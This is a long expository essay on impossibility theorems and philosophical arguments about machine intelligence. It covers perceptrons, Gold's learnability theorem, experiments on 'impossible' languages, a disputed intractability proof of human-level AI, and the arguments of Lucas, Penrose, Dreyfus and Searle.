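John von Neumann designed the self-copying machine and also wrote a famous impossibility proof in physics that failed, so skill alone can't explain why one argument held and the other did not. Universal claims can hold up as well as existence claims. The second half of Shannon's theorem is the universal claim that no code can keep errors arbitrarily rare at a rate above capacity, and it has held up as well as the first half, which is an existence claim.

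Shannon and von Neumann both worked with objects they had defined exactly. A code is a list of strings, so Shannon could make a claim about every code and be sure that nobody would later invent one it didn't cover. Von Neumann made up the rules of his grid, and he needed only one machine that could copy itself under them. But when he argued against hidden-variable theories in 1932, nobody could list them all, so he had to assume something about theories that no one had thought of yet, and Bohm's later theory did not satisfy that assumption.

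Mistakes also did less damage in the self-copying machine than they can in an impossibility proof. Von Neumann needed only some working version, and his overall plan was sound, so Burks could redesign a faulty component when he found one. If an impossibility proof relies on a false assumption, the repaired theorem may no longer rule out what people cared about.

Two famous successes don't show how often arguments of this kind succeed. For centuries inventors have drawn detailed plans for perpetual-motion machines, each an argument that such a machine is possible, and none of the machines has worked. The plans relied on wheels and weights behaving as the inventor hoped. Von Neumann, by contrast, gave an exact rule for every cell in his grid, so Burks could trace what each component would do and find the ones that failed.

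## Theorems about what learning machines cannot do

A learning machine changes its settings in response to examples, so nobody has to program its final behaviour by hand. To prove that no such machine can do a certain thing, a mathematician has to define which machines count, what examples they get and what counts as success. Three well-known theorems of this kind are correct under their own definitions, but people then applied them to machines, children and data that did not fit those definitions.

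### Single-layer perceptrons

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The simplest version multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if not. Training adjusts the weights after each mistake, and a theorem guarantees that this procedure eventually finds correct weights if any exist.

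For some tasks, no suitable weights and threshold exist. The smallest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If the inputs are x and y, their weights are u and v, and the threshold is t, the perceptron outputs 1 when ux + vy > t. To compute exclusive-or, u, v and t would have to meet four conditions.

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so u > t.
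- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so v > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so u + v ≤ t.

But if u and v are each greater than t, then u + v is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so u + v is greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find values of u, v and t that meet all the conditions.

An extra layer of two units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One unit gives 1 when x + y > 0.5, which means at least one input is 1. The second gives 1 when x + y > 1.5, which means both are. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and gives 1 if the difference is above 0.5.

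| x | y | At least one | Both | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved more general limits, which they had begun to publish in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967). Their perceptrons classify a picture by taking a weighted vote of fixed detectors. A detector that covered the whole picture might be able to classify it alone, so they restricted how much each one could cover. One of their theorems is that if every detector covers only a small area, no perceptron can determine whether a figure is all in one piece.

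The proof uses a long figure in two pieces, with ends too far apart for any detector to cover both. A small change at either end would join the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. To classify the original and the two figures with a single change correctly, the vote has to be below the threshold for the original, and each change on its own has to raise it above. Detectors near one end cannot react to a change at the other, so when both changes are made, the two increases add up. The vote is then even higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the changes at the two ends as the inputs.

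Larger detectors would help, but Minsky and Papert calculated that even on a grid of 100 by 100 points, some detectors would each need input from many hundreds of points. A conventional computer program could do the same task with very little memory.

### The judgement about many layers

These theorems are still correct, but they apply only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Researchers in the 1960s already knew that more layers could overcome the limits, but they lacked a good way to train the extra layers. When a network with several layers gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which of its units should change.

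Minsky and Papert had an opinion, but no theorem, about whether the perceptron's virtues would carry over to many layers. They saw no reason to think so, in a passage that Olazaran (1991) quotes at length in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might yet discover "some powerful convergence theorem". Many readers nevertheless took their book to show that neural networks in general had no future. That conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that nobody would find a practical way to train several layers. In the terms of Dardashti's account of no-go theorems, these readers gave up the goal when they could have dropped the restriction to a single layer.

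Perceptron researchers objected at the time. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block wrote in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. He also pointed out that people cannot see connectedness at a glance either. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows one connected pattern and one disconnected one, and it is virtually impossible to tell by looking which is which. Block's point is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it does not help anyone who wanted a machine that could detect connectedness.

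In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation the standard way to train several layers. Others had described versions of the method earlier. It starts by replacing the sharp threshold, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves a thresholded output exactly as it was and so gives no hint about which direction would help. With a smooth curve in its place, a small change to any weight produces a small change in the final error. The chain rule of calculus then gives the rate at which the error E changes with each weight w, working back from the output layer to the earlier ones. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error,

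new w = w − η ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions, a network with one intermediate layer can learn exclusive-or from its four examples.

Backpropagation has no general guarantee of success and can get stuck on poor weights, so neural networks revived without the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had imagined. They had explained why such a theorem matters less than it seems. A machine that tried every possible setting in turn would also find the right one eventually, so the important question is how fast a machine learns. They held that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

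### Whether the book stopped the money

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in early neural network research and found that most of the damage to the field came before *Perceptrons*, the book often said to have stopped it for more than a decade. Bernard Widrow, who led one of the main projects, had already moved to engineering problems such as antennas. A group at SRI gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in 1971, but he had struggled to fund this work. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the US Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main backer, said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants "well before" the book appeared.

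Growth in American science funding also slowed from about 1965, and military agencies increasingly wanted applications. A speaker at Rosenblatt's memorial blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a condition in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that tied research money to military needs. According to Olazaran, the book gave a "last push" to a field already in crisis, and many of its arguments had been circulating since the mid-1960s.

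In a later article, Olazaran traces the official version of the story to the success of symbolic AI, the rival approach that programs machines with explicit symbols and rules. His thesis goes further and denies that either side's case was intrinsically superior. That is fair to the dispute about networks with many layers, where Minsky and Papert had only a hunch and their opponents had promises, but not to the theorems, which nobody could have refuted.

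### Learning from correct sentences only

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem that linguists and psychologists later used in arguments about how children learn language. He treated a language as a set of sentences. A learner receives an endless list of sentences from the language, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every sentence eventually appears. Nobody tells the learner that something is not a sentence. After each new sentence the learner guesses a grammar. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes, whether or not the learner knows it has reached that point.

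Gold proved that for some collections of languages, no single learner can learn every language in the collection. In one such collection, every sentence is a row of a's. Language 1 contains only "a", language 2 contains "a" and "aa", and so on. The collection also includes an infinite language that contains every row, however long.

Suppose a learner could identify every language in this collection. An opponent begins by repeating "a". This is a proper list for language 1, so the learner must eventually guess language 1. The opponent then adds "aa" and repeats the two sentences until the learner guesses language 2, then adds "aaa", and so on forever. The complete list contains every row of a's, so it is a proper list for the infinite language. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on that language. So no learner can identify the whole collection.

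A learner that guesses only the sentences it has heard will eventually identify any finite language, but never an infinite one. If it instead jumps to an infinite language, it will be wrong when the true language is a finite part of it, and hearing more correct sentences will never reveal the mistake. This problem arises for any collection of languages that includes all the finite ones and at least one infinite one, however much computing power the learner has. The standard families of formal grammar, such as context-free grammars, all generate collections like this.

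### The argument for innate grammar

Parents rarely tell children which sentences are ungrammatical, yet children learn to speak. According to Kent Johnson (2004), many cognitive scientists have argued from this that something other than correction must keep the child from settling on a language that is too permissive. Because this ability seems specific to language and the child has not learned it, they conclude that it must be innate. Johnson notes that people often regard Gold's theorem as the precise mathematical form of this argument. Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin report that such negative results have been thought to support the view that possible human languages are very few, perhaps even finite in number.

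Gold's theorem supports a much weaker conclusion. Under his conditions, a learner does need some restriction on the languages it considers, but the restriction need not be specific to language. A limit on memory, for example, might be enough. The collection of languages can also be infinite, since the cautious learner identifies every finite language and there are infinitely many of them.

The theorem's conditions also differ from those in which children learn language. Gold's learner must succeed on every possible list of sentences, including one chosen by an opponent who watches its guesses and times each new sentence to mislead it. Parents do not choose their sentences this way. Gold himself suggested that the order in which children hear sentences might be restricted, or that children might receive corrections nobody had noticed.

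Two years later, in his doctoral thesis, James Horning assumed instead that each sentence comes at random from a grammar that gives every sentence a probability, and that the learner starts with some credence in each possible grammar. Such a learner can use the absence of a sentence as evidence.

Suppose a learner must choose between a language with the sentences "a" and "aa" and a larger one that also has "aaa", and that speakers use all the sentences of their language equally often. After 20 sentences without a single "aaa", the evidence is (3/2)²⁰, or about 3,300, times more probable under the smaller language. Even a learner that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger language should now prefer the smaller one. Horning proved that for context-free grammars with probabilities, a learner that weighs evidence this way will settle on a correct grammar with probability 1.

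Others have since extended the idea. Chater and Vitanyi (2006) showed how an ideal learner could use missing constructions to reject grammars that allow too much. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) gives a procedure that almost surely identifies any probability distribution in a broad computable class from a large enough random sample, though nobody can say in advance how large that sample must be.

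Gold's theorem still stands. Horning proved a different theorem under conditions somewhat closer to real life. His learner is not a realistic model of a child either, because it has to compare so many grammars that learning would take far too long, and his proof assumes that sentences are independent random draws, which real sentences are not. He removed one reason for thinking that learning from correct sentences is impossible, but did not show that children do it without innate grammar.

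Specialists seem to have recognised this hidden assumption early. *grammatical zombies* (2012), a post on a blog by linguists who favour innate grammar, says that nearly every serious scholar of learnability since the late 1960s has considered Gold's standard too strict and preferred probabilistic versions. The assumption was easier to miss for people who only cited the result.

### Impossible languages

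If an innate grammar makes some languages impossible for people to learn, we might expect a machine without one to learn those languages as easily as English. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors drew this contrast in the *New York Times* in 2023. They wrote that large language models, neural networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text, are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

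An "impossible" language breaks constraints that linguists believe all human languages obey, for example by placing a verb's ending four words after the verb. *Language Re-generation* (2026) points out that even if humans cannot learn such a language, learning it may still be a well-defined problem that a neural network could solve.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) complained that Chomsky's claim had almost no experimental support and set out to test it. They trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, from scratch on English and on altered versions of English. Some versions shuffled the tokens (words or parts of words) of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule. Others reversed all or part of the sentence, or moved verb markers four places to the right. The researchers trained five copies of the model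 on each language, each from a different random starting point.

They compared the languages by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. English or its closest equivalent always did best. Random shuffles did worst, followed by fixed shuffles of the whole sentence. But the gaps were much smaller for reversed sentences and minimal for displaced verb markers. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, used those small gaps to argue for the opposite conclusion, since GPT-2 had learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English.

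Later studies tried languages other than English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages from four families, using the same sentences in translation and three runs per condition. In 11 of the 12, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions at every stage of training. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave a very slightly lower perplexity. Perplexity did not cleanly separate real languages from altered ones when compared across languages, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled within groups of three tokens.

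Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached a very different result. They compared nine languages with six altered versions of each, and the real language did better in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27 on average. The fully reversed version was easier to learn than the original in seven of the nine languages.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues mostly used shuffles, which Kallini and colleagues had found hardest. One alteration in the study by Ziv and colleagues only swaps the first and third tokens, which leaves most of a long sentence intact, so similar scores are to be expected. Ziv and colleagues also count a tiny difference the same as a large one. When they swapped neighbouring tokens throughout the sentence, the real language did better in eight of nine cases. They also prepared and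 trained their models differently, apparently with a single run per condition, and they concede that such choices could affect the results.

Research in 2026 has not settled the matter. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final prediction error of 0.83 for natural language, 1.63 for a language that marks negation by an unnatural parity rule, and 1.81 for reversed sentences. Reversal increased the error much more than in earlier studies, but each condition was run only once, so this result is weak evidence.

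McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested one possible explanation for the trouble with shuffles. In human languages, words that help to predict each other tend to be close together. They built artificial languages of six symbols by interleaving several independent sequences, so that the nearest symbols gave no help in predicting the next one. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score on all of these languages, but it took longer to learn those whose related symbols were further apart. Distance slowed learning but didn't prevent it, at least in very simple languages.

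Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table shows the percentage by which each alteration raised perplexity. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1) | Llama 3.2 (3) | Qwen2.5 (0.5) | Qwen2.5 (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle by sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
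| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models master impossible languages. That is nearly right for late verb markers and partial reversal, but the largest model still does 17% worse on a fixed shuffle. Size also doesn't fully explain the results, since the smallest Qwen model has smaller gaps than a Llama model six times its size. The Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text before training on the altered English, so they were learning a distortion of a language they had already learned, which is a different task from learning an impossible language from scratch.

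The comparison with people is less clear than the word "impossible" implies. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real language, according to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by two researchers who co-wrote the 2024 study. Defenders of innate grammar put more weight on the same experiment's finding that the volunteers used different brain regions for the two kinds of rule.

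Chomsky's claim is therefore false as he stated it, because fixed shuffles make learning harder for GPT-2 in most of these experiments. This doesn't show that language models share human constraints, since counting rules that linguists consider impossible often barely affect their learning. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* concludes only that a learner may need some built-in biases, which can be mild and need not be specific to language. That undermines the argument from Gold's theorem that every possible learner needs an innate grammar. Language models have none, and they learn to write grammatical English without a list of forbidden sentences. Children hear far fewer words than most of these models are trained on, so they may still need more built-in help.

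### The intractability proof of 2024

The most ambitious of the three theorems is about human-like intelligence as a whole. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is *intractable* if, for every method of solving it, the time needed grows unreasonably fast with the problem's size. The paper concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

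They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many samples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method. Each sample pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some set length, that chooses acceptable behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. In symbols, the program must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

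where B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of acceptable ones in situation s, and ε is a small margin. If one behaviour in ten is acceptable, guessing succeeds 10% of the time and the program has to do a little better. She may even fail on most attempts. The bar looks very low, so a proof that nobody can clear it seems all the more impressive.

The proof works by reduction, showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. In the hard problem, someone receives samples of inputs and outputs and must determine whether a short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Complexity theorists have shown that no fast method can do this in general, unless some widely held conjectures are false. If Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on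 any data, she could apply it to the samples and see whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve the hard problem quickly, so no such method exists if the conjectures are true.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI with human-like or human-level cognition.) They introduce the problem with samples of human behaviour, but their proof allows samples from any source that a fast program could imitate. The reduction doesn't work if a method can learn very well from human behaviour but fail on the peculiar data of the hard problem, and such a method might exist.

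Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show how much the proof leaves out. The mathematics does not depend on what the samples are about, so the same argument would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, yet neural networks have done so since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning the trivial task of separating bright images from dark ones.

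The theorem still holds for arbitrary data. Given the usual conjectures, no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s. Cryptographers, for example, design codes so that nobody can learn the pattern from samples. But human behaviour is highly structured, since chess players make legal moves and people rarely utter random strings of letters.

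Van Rooij and colleagues have a partial answer, because their proof covers only data that a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes far too little, since a fast program can also generate endless gibberish. Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that the real problem is at least as hard as the one in their proof, because the proof gives Ingenia ideal conditions. Guerzhoy rejects this claim too. The proof does make Ingenia's task easier in some ways, but it may make it harder in another by requiring her method to work on every kind of data.

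Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including encryption with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy finds this unpromising. If the samples include the written working, the pattern may become easy to learn. If they leave out a secret key, nobody could predict the result, but that has little to do with intelligence. A repaired proof would also have to account for learning methods that suit their data. The early ImageNet networks, for example, had a design suited to photographs, the kind of prior structure that Minsky and Papert had asked for in 1969. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning cannot achieve human-like AI, and does not claim to have shown that it can.

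His objection defeats the claim to a formal proof, yet later papers in cognitive science still cite the theorem as if it settled the question. Restoring the theorem would require a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to use in a reduction, and nobody has one.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue for the same conclusion without this theorem. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they maintain that AGI is mathematically impossible because humans are complex systems, and no model of the kinds we can generate will capture their behaviour. They reject the reply that neural networks can approximate any function, and they attribute rising test scores partly to leaked questions and badly built tests. Even if both criticisms are right, they only remove objections to the claim that AGI is impossible and do not prove it.

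## Philosophers' arguments against machine intelligence

Long before anyone had a theory of machine learning, philosophers argued from the nature of proof, skill or understanding that machines could never match the human mind. Their arguments are closer to the orthogonality debate than anything in geometry or physics, because that debate also moves from concepts to conclusions about what a machine's mind can be.

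A philosopher who says that machines cannot think may mean that they will always fail at some task, or that they will succeed without understanding or consciousness. A machine that does the task refutes the first claim but does not affect the second.

### Turning arguments into predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) propose a way to test such arguments. They first look for a falsifiable prediction, meaning something we should expect to see if the argument is right and not otherwise. If they find none, they try to derive one from the intuitions behind the argument. They accept that the philosopher may reject the resulting prediction, but warn readers not to make an argument they dislike look weaker than it is.

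An argument often predicts less than it seems to. Bruce Edmonds, for example, argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. His argument doesn't rule out a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for hidden assumptions, whether or not the philosopher was aware of them. Finding one usually lowers confidence in the conclusion, because the argument doesn't apply to futures in which the assumption is false. Identifying the assumption also narrows the dispute to a question that some expert may be able to answer.

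Armstrong and colleagues have little faith in expert judgement on its own. Experts do well when similar problems recur and they soon learn whether they were right, but AI forecasters have neither advantage. In a collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of 26 years against 27 (leaving out dates beyond 2100). The inventor Ray Kurzweil did better with his 1999 predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers rated 42% of them true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific claims. However, a review that Kurzweil commissioned scored him at 102 out of 108.

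### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas based his argument on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system S that can handle ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent S therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

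Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows.

1. A machine works by fixed rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. A human mind can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything a mind can do, and minds are not machines.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Lucas points out that even a machine that follows a rule to add such sentences endlessly has one it cannot prove.

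The problem is in step 3. Gödel's proof shows that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove this conditional too. To do better than S, a person has to know that S is consistent, which S cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Lucas thinks people can know informally that they are consistent, since they reject contradictions when they notice them. But he also recalls that the original theory of sets looked like common sense and turned out to be contradictory.

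The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* collects other objections. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that if a human mind does match some formal system, the system may be too complicated for anyone to find its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that hardly shows that they have a superior kind of mind. Gödel himself concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable.

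Armstrong and colleagues find the hidden assumption in step 1, where Lucas takes for granted that a program on a real computer behaves more like a logically omniscient system, which has every consequence of its axioms at once, than like a person. A chatbot follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but the sentences it writes are not theorems of those rules. It can contradict itself and then withdraw the mistake, much as people do.

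Lucas anticipated part of this objection. He replied that a fallible machine that corrects itself is still subject to Gödel's theorem, and that only a fundamentally inconsistent one would escape it. But his reply assumes that a consistent system underlies the mistakes, and nobody can say what that system would be for a chatbot or a person.

Lucas made almost no claim about performance. He allowed that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and said that if a very complex one ever got the Gödel question right, it "would cease to be a machine". This rules out any machine as a counterexample. The best prediction Armstrong and colleagues could draw from his argument was that self-reference would cause problems for advanced AI. So far self-reference has not noticeably slowed the field, and language models can talk about themselves and explain Gödel's proof. This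 counts against the intuition behind the argument more than against the argument itself.

### Penrose's version

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Penrose (1996) restates the central argument of the second book in a reply to nine critics.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof that people could in principle use.
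2. Mathematicians trust their own methods. So if they are F, then F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The same goes for F′, which is F with the added statement "we are F".
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is then true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But mathematicians have just worked out that it is true if they are F, which is the kind of reasoning F′ should contain.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures human mathematical understanding.

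David Chalmers objected to step 2, arguing that the assumption that we *know* we are sound leads to a contradiction whether or not minds are computers. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the argument covers only statements of the form "this computation never stops".

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that real mathematicians are not sound, since they accepted a false proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and that his argument concerns what mathematicians can perceive in principle. This answers the objection, but it makes the argument about an ideal mathematician, and a computer could match actual mathematicians without matching the ideal. Penrose grants that this "may perhaps seem not unreasonable", but thinks it does not explain how people get as close to the ideal as they do.

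Penrose made riskier predictions than Lucas about what machines could do. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a conversation with an imaginary robot mathematician, and Penrose said he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". That prediction has failed. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), which argues that language models still lack something profound, accepts that by many measures they have passed Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in a text conversation. Penrose also expected that sensitive enough questioning would in most cases eventually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. He set no time limit, so a defender can always ask for more sensitive questions.

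Penrose also wanted to show that computational methods could never produce a robot capable of real mathematical understanding. Aaronson (2026) reports, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues had used the hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs unpredictable insight and not just hard work. It is also the kind of statement Penrose's argument is about, since it is equivalent to saying that a certain search for a counterexample will never stop.

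The proof weakens the expectation that drew people to his argument from Gödel's theorem, that machines would do poorly at serious mathematics. It does not refute the argument itself, because a machine could prove any number of such statements and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence.

People sympathetic to Penrose can reply that proving theorems is not the same as insight. *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*, by the blogger ejhong, lists achievements that might still count as insight, such as inventing a new mathematical framework or knowing that a theorem is true before having any proof. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof ought to give people understanding and that the AI proofs do not, though it is not a defense of Penrose. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard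 as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

An unreadable proof shows that people have not understood something, but not whether the model understood it. The demand for a new framework is more useful because it can be tested against AI systems' performance, provided that its defenders say beforehand what would count as a new framework.

### Dreyfus on human skill

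The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. His case, as Armstrong and colleagues describe it, was roughly as follows.

1. People recognise objects and understand ambiguous sentences by drawing on context and unconscious processes.
2. Digital computers operate in a very different way, by carrying out explicit instructions.
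3. So digital computers will stall well short of human intelligence, and in the long run researchers must look to "non-digital automata".

Unlike Lucas, Dreyfus argued almost entirely about performance. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965. The reasons he gave for them were often right too. He said the optimism of the day would fade and decent chess programs were a long way off. He expected ambiguity in language to be a serious obstacle, and described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

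Few people could have known at the time that Dreyfus would prove more accurate than the leading experts he was contradicting, since he had no background in computing. Four of those experts, including Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky, had written the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name. They thought that ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable than Dreyfus by any reasonable measure, but turned out much worse.

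Dreyfus was too pessimistic about what digital computers would be able to do. He wrote that "the boundary" of their abilities "may be near", and he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods. By 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages into something understandable and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

Events since then make the overreach look worse. Wright (2026), in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, recalls that AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a far more complicated game than chess, less than twenty years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. More seriously for Dreyfus, language models running on ordinary digital hardware now cope with ambiguous sentences and context. The Dartmouth proposal, by contrast, now looks better. Its timetable was hopeless, since Armstrong and colleagues wrote that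 nobody had successfully completed its tasks even by 2014, but machines now use language and solve problems once reserved for people.

Both of Dreyfus's premises can be true while his conclusion is false. A neural network follows explicit instructions for arithmetic, but it learns from examples what an ambiguous sentence means. Dreyfus tacitly assumed that if a computer follows explicit rules, its skill must also consist of explicit rules. He was right about the programs of 1965, but like many readers of *Perceptrons*, he mistook the limits of existing methods for the limits of all machines.

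Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues discount this, because Dreyfus's 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit to what AI can do. A better defence of Dreyfus is that trained networks fit his description of human skill more closely than the rule-based programs he was attacking did.

People disagree about how much credit Dreyfus deserves. In the comments under *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the Dreyfus analysis, one reader called him a stopped clock. A program that always answers "A" will score 75% on a test in which 75% of the cases belong to class A, without having learned anything. Likewise, someone who says "never" to every proposed AI achievement will seem right until the achievements arrive. Another commenter replied that Dreyfus gave specific reasons, and that they were correct. He deserves credit for that diagnosis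 of early AI, but his reasons concerned the methods then in use, so they did not support the claim that AI would never succeed.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle argued against what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has beliefs, understanding and other mental states.

1. Suppose that a program answers questions in Chinese so well that nobody can tell it from a Chinese speaker.
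2. Searle, who knows no Chinese, could sit in a room and carry out the same program from written instructions, and he would give the same answers.
3. He would not understand Chinese, and nobody else is in the room to understand it.
4. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that the room lacks.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the whole system (Searle, the instructions and his notes) understands Chinese, even though Searle does not. He answered that he could memorise the instructions and do everything in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. His critics think there might then be an understanding of Chinese in his head that he does not share.

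Armstrong and colleagues list four assumptions a reader has to accept: that the room preserves the relevant features of the program, that intuitions about the room are a good guide to programs, that the room only shuffles symbols, and that people do something more than that. The second looks doubtful once we do the arithmetic. Even GPT-2 small needs roughly 250 million multiplications and additions to produce one piece of a word. At ten seconds each, Searle would take nearly eighty years without a break. Such a room may still contain no understanding. But our sense that it *obviously* contains none comes from picturing something else, a man with a few sheets of paper, much as someone trying to picture transparent iron might only picture a heavy sort of glass.

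Searle held that a computer that behaved like a human being in every way would still not understand, but he put no limit on how well computers could perform. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from the intuitions in his paper.

| Prediction | Verdict in 2014 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help in designing better AI | Correct | Doubtful |
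| AI built from hand-written symbols and logic will not succeed | Correct | Still correct |
| A project with brain-like components is likelier to succeed than one that copies what the mind does, other things being equal | Too early to judge | Some evidence against |

Their evidence for the first two predictions was that researchers had abandoned hand-written symbols. This supports the second prediction well but hardly supports the first, and later language models learned from huge amounts of text without anyone having solved the philosophical problem.

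For the third prediction, they imagined two teams trying to pass the Turing test, one writing ordinary software and the other building with brain-like parts. Ordinary software passed first. Neural networks borrow some ideas from the brain, but on a computer they are still programs, which is what Searle objected to. The race was unequal, though, because far more money and effort went into software.

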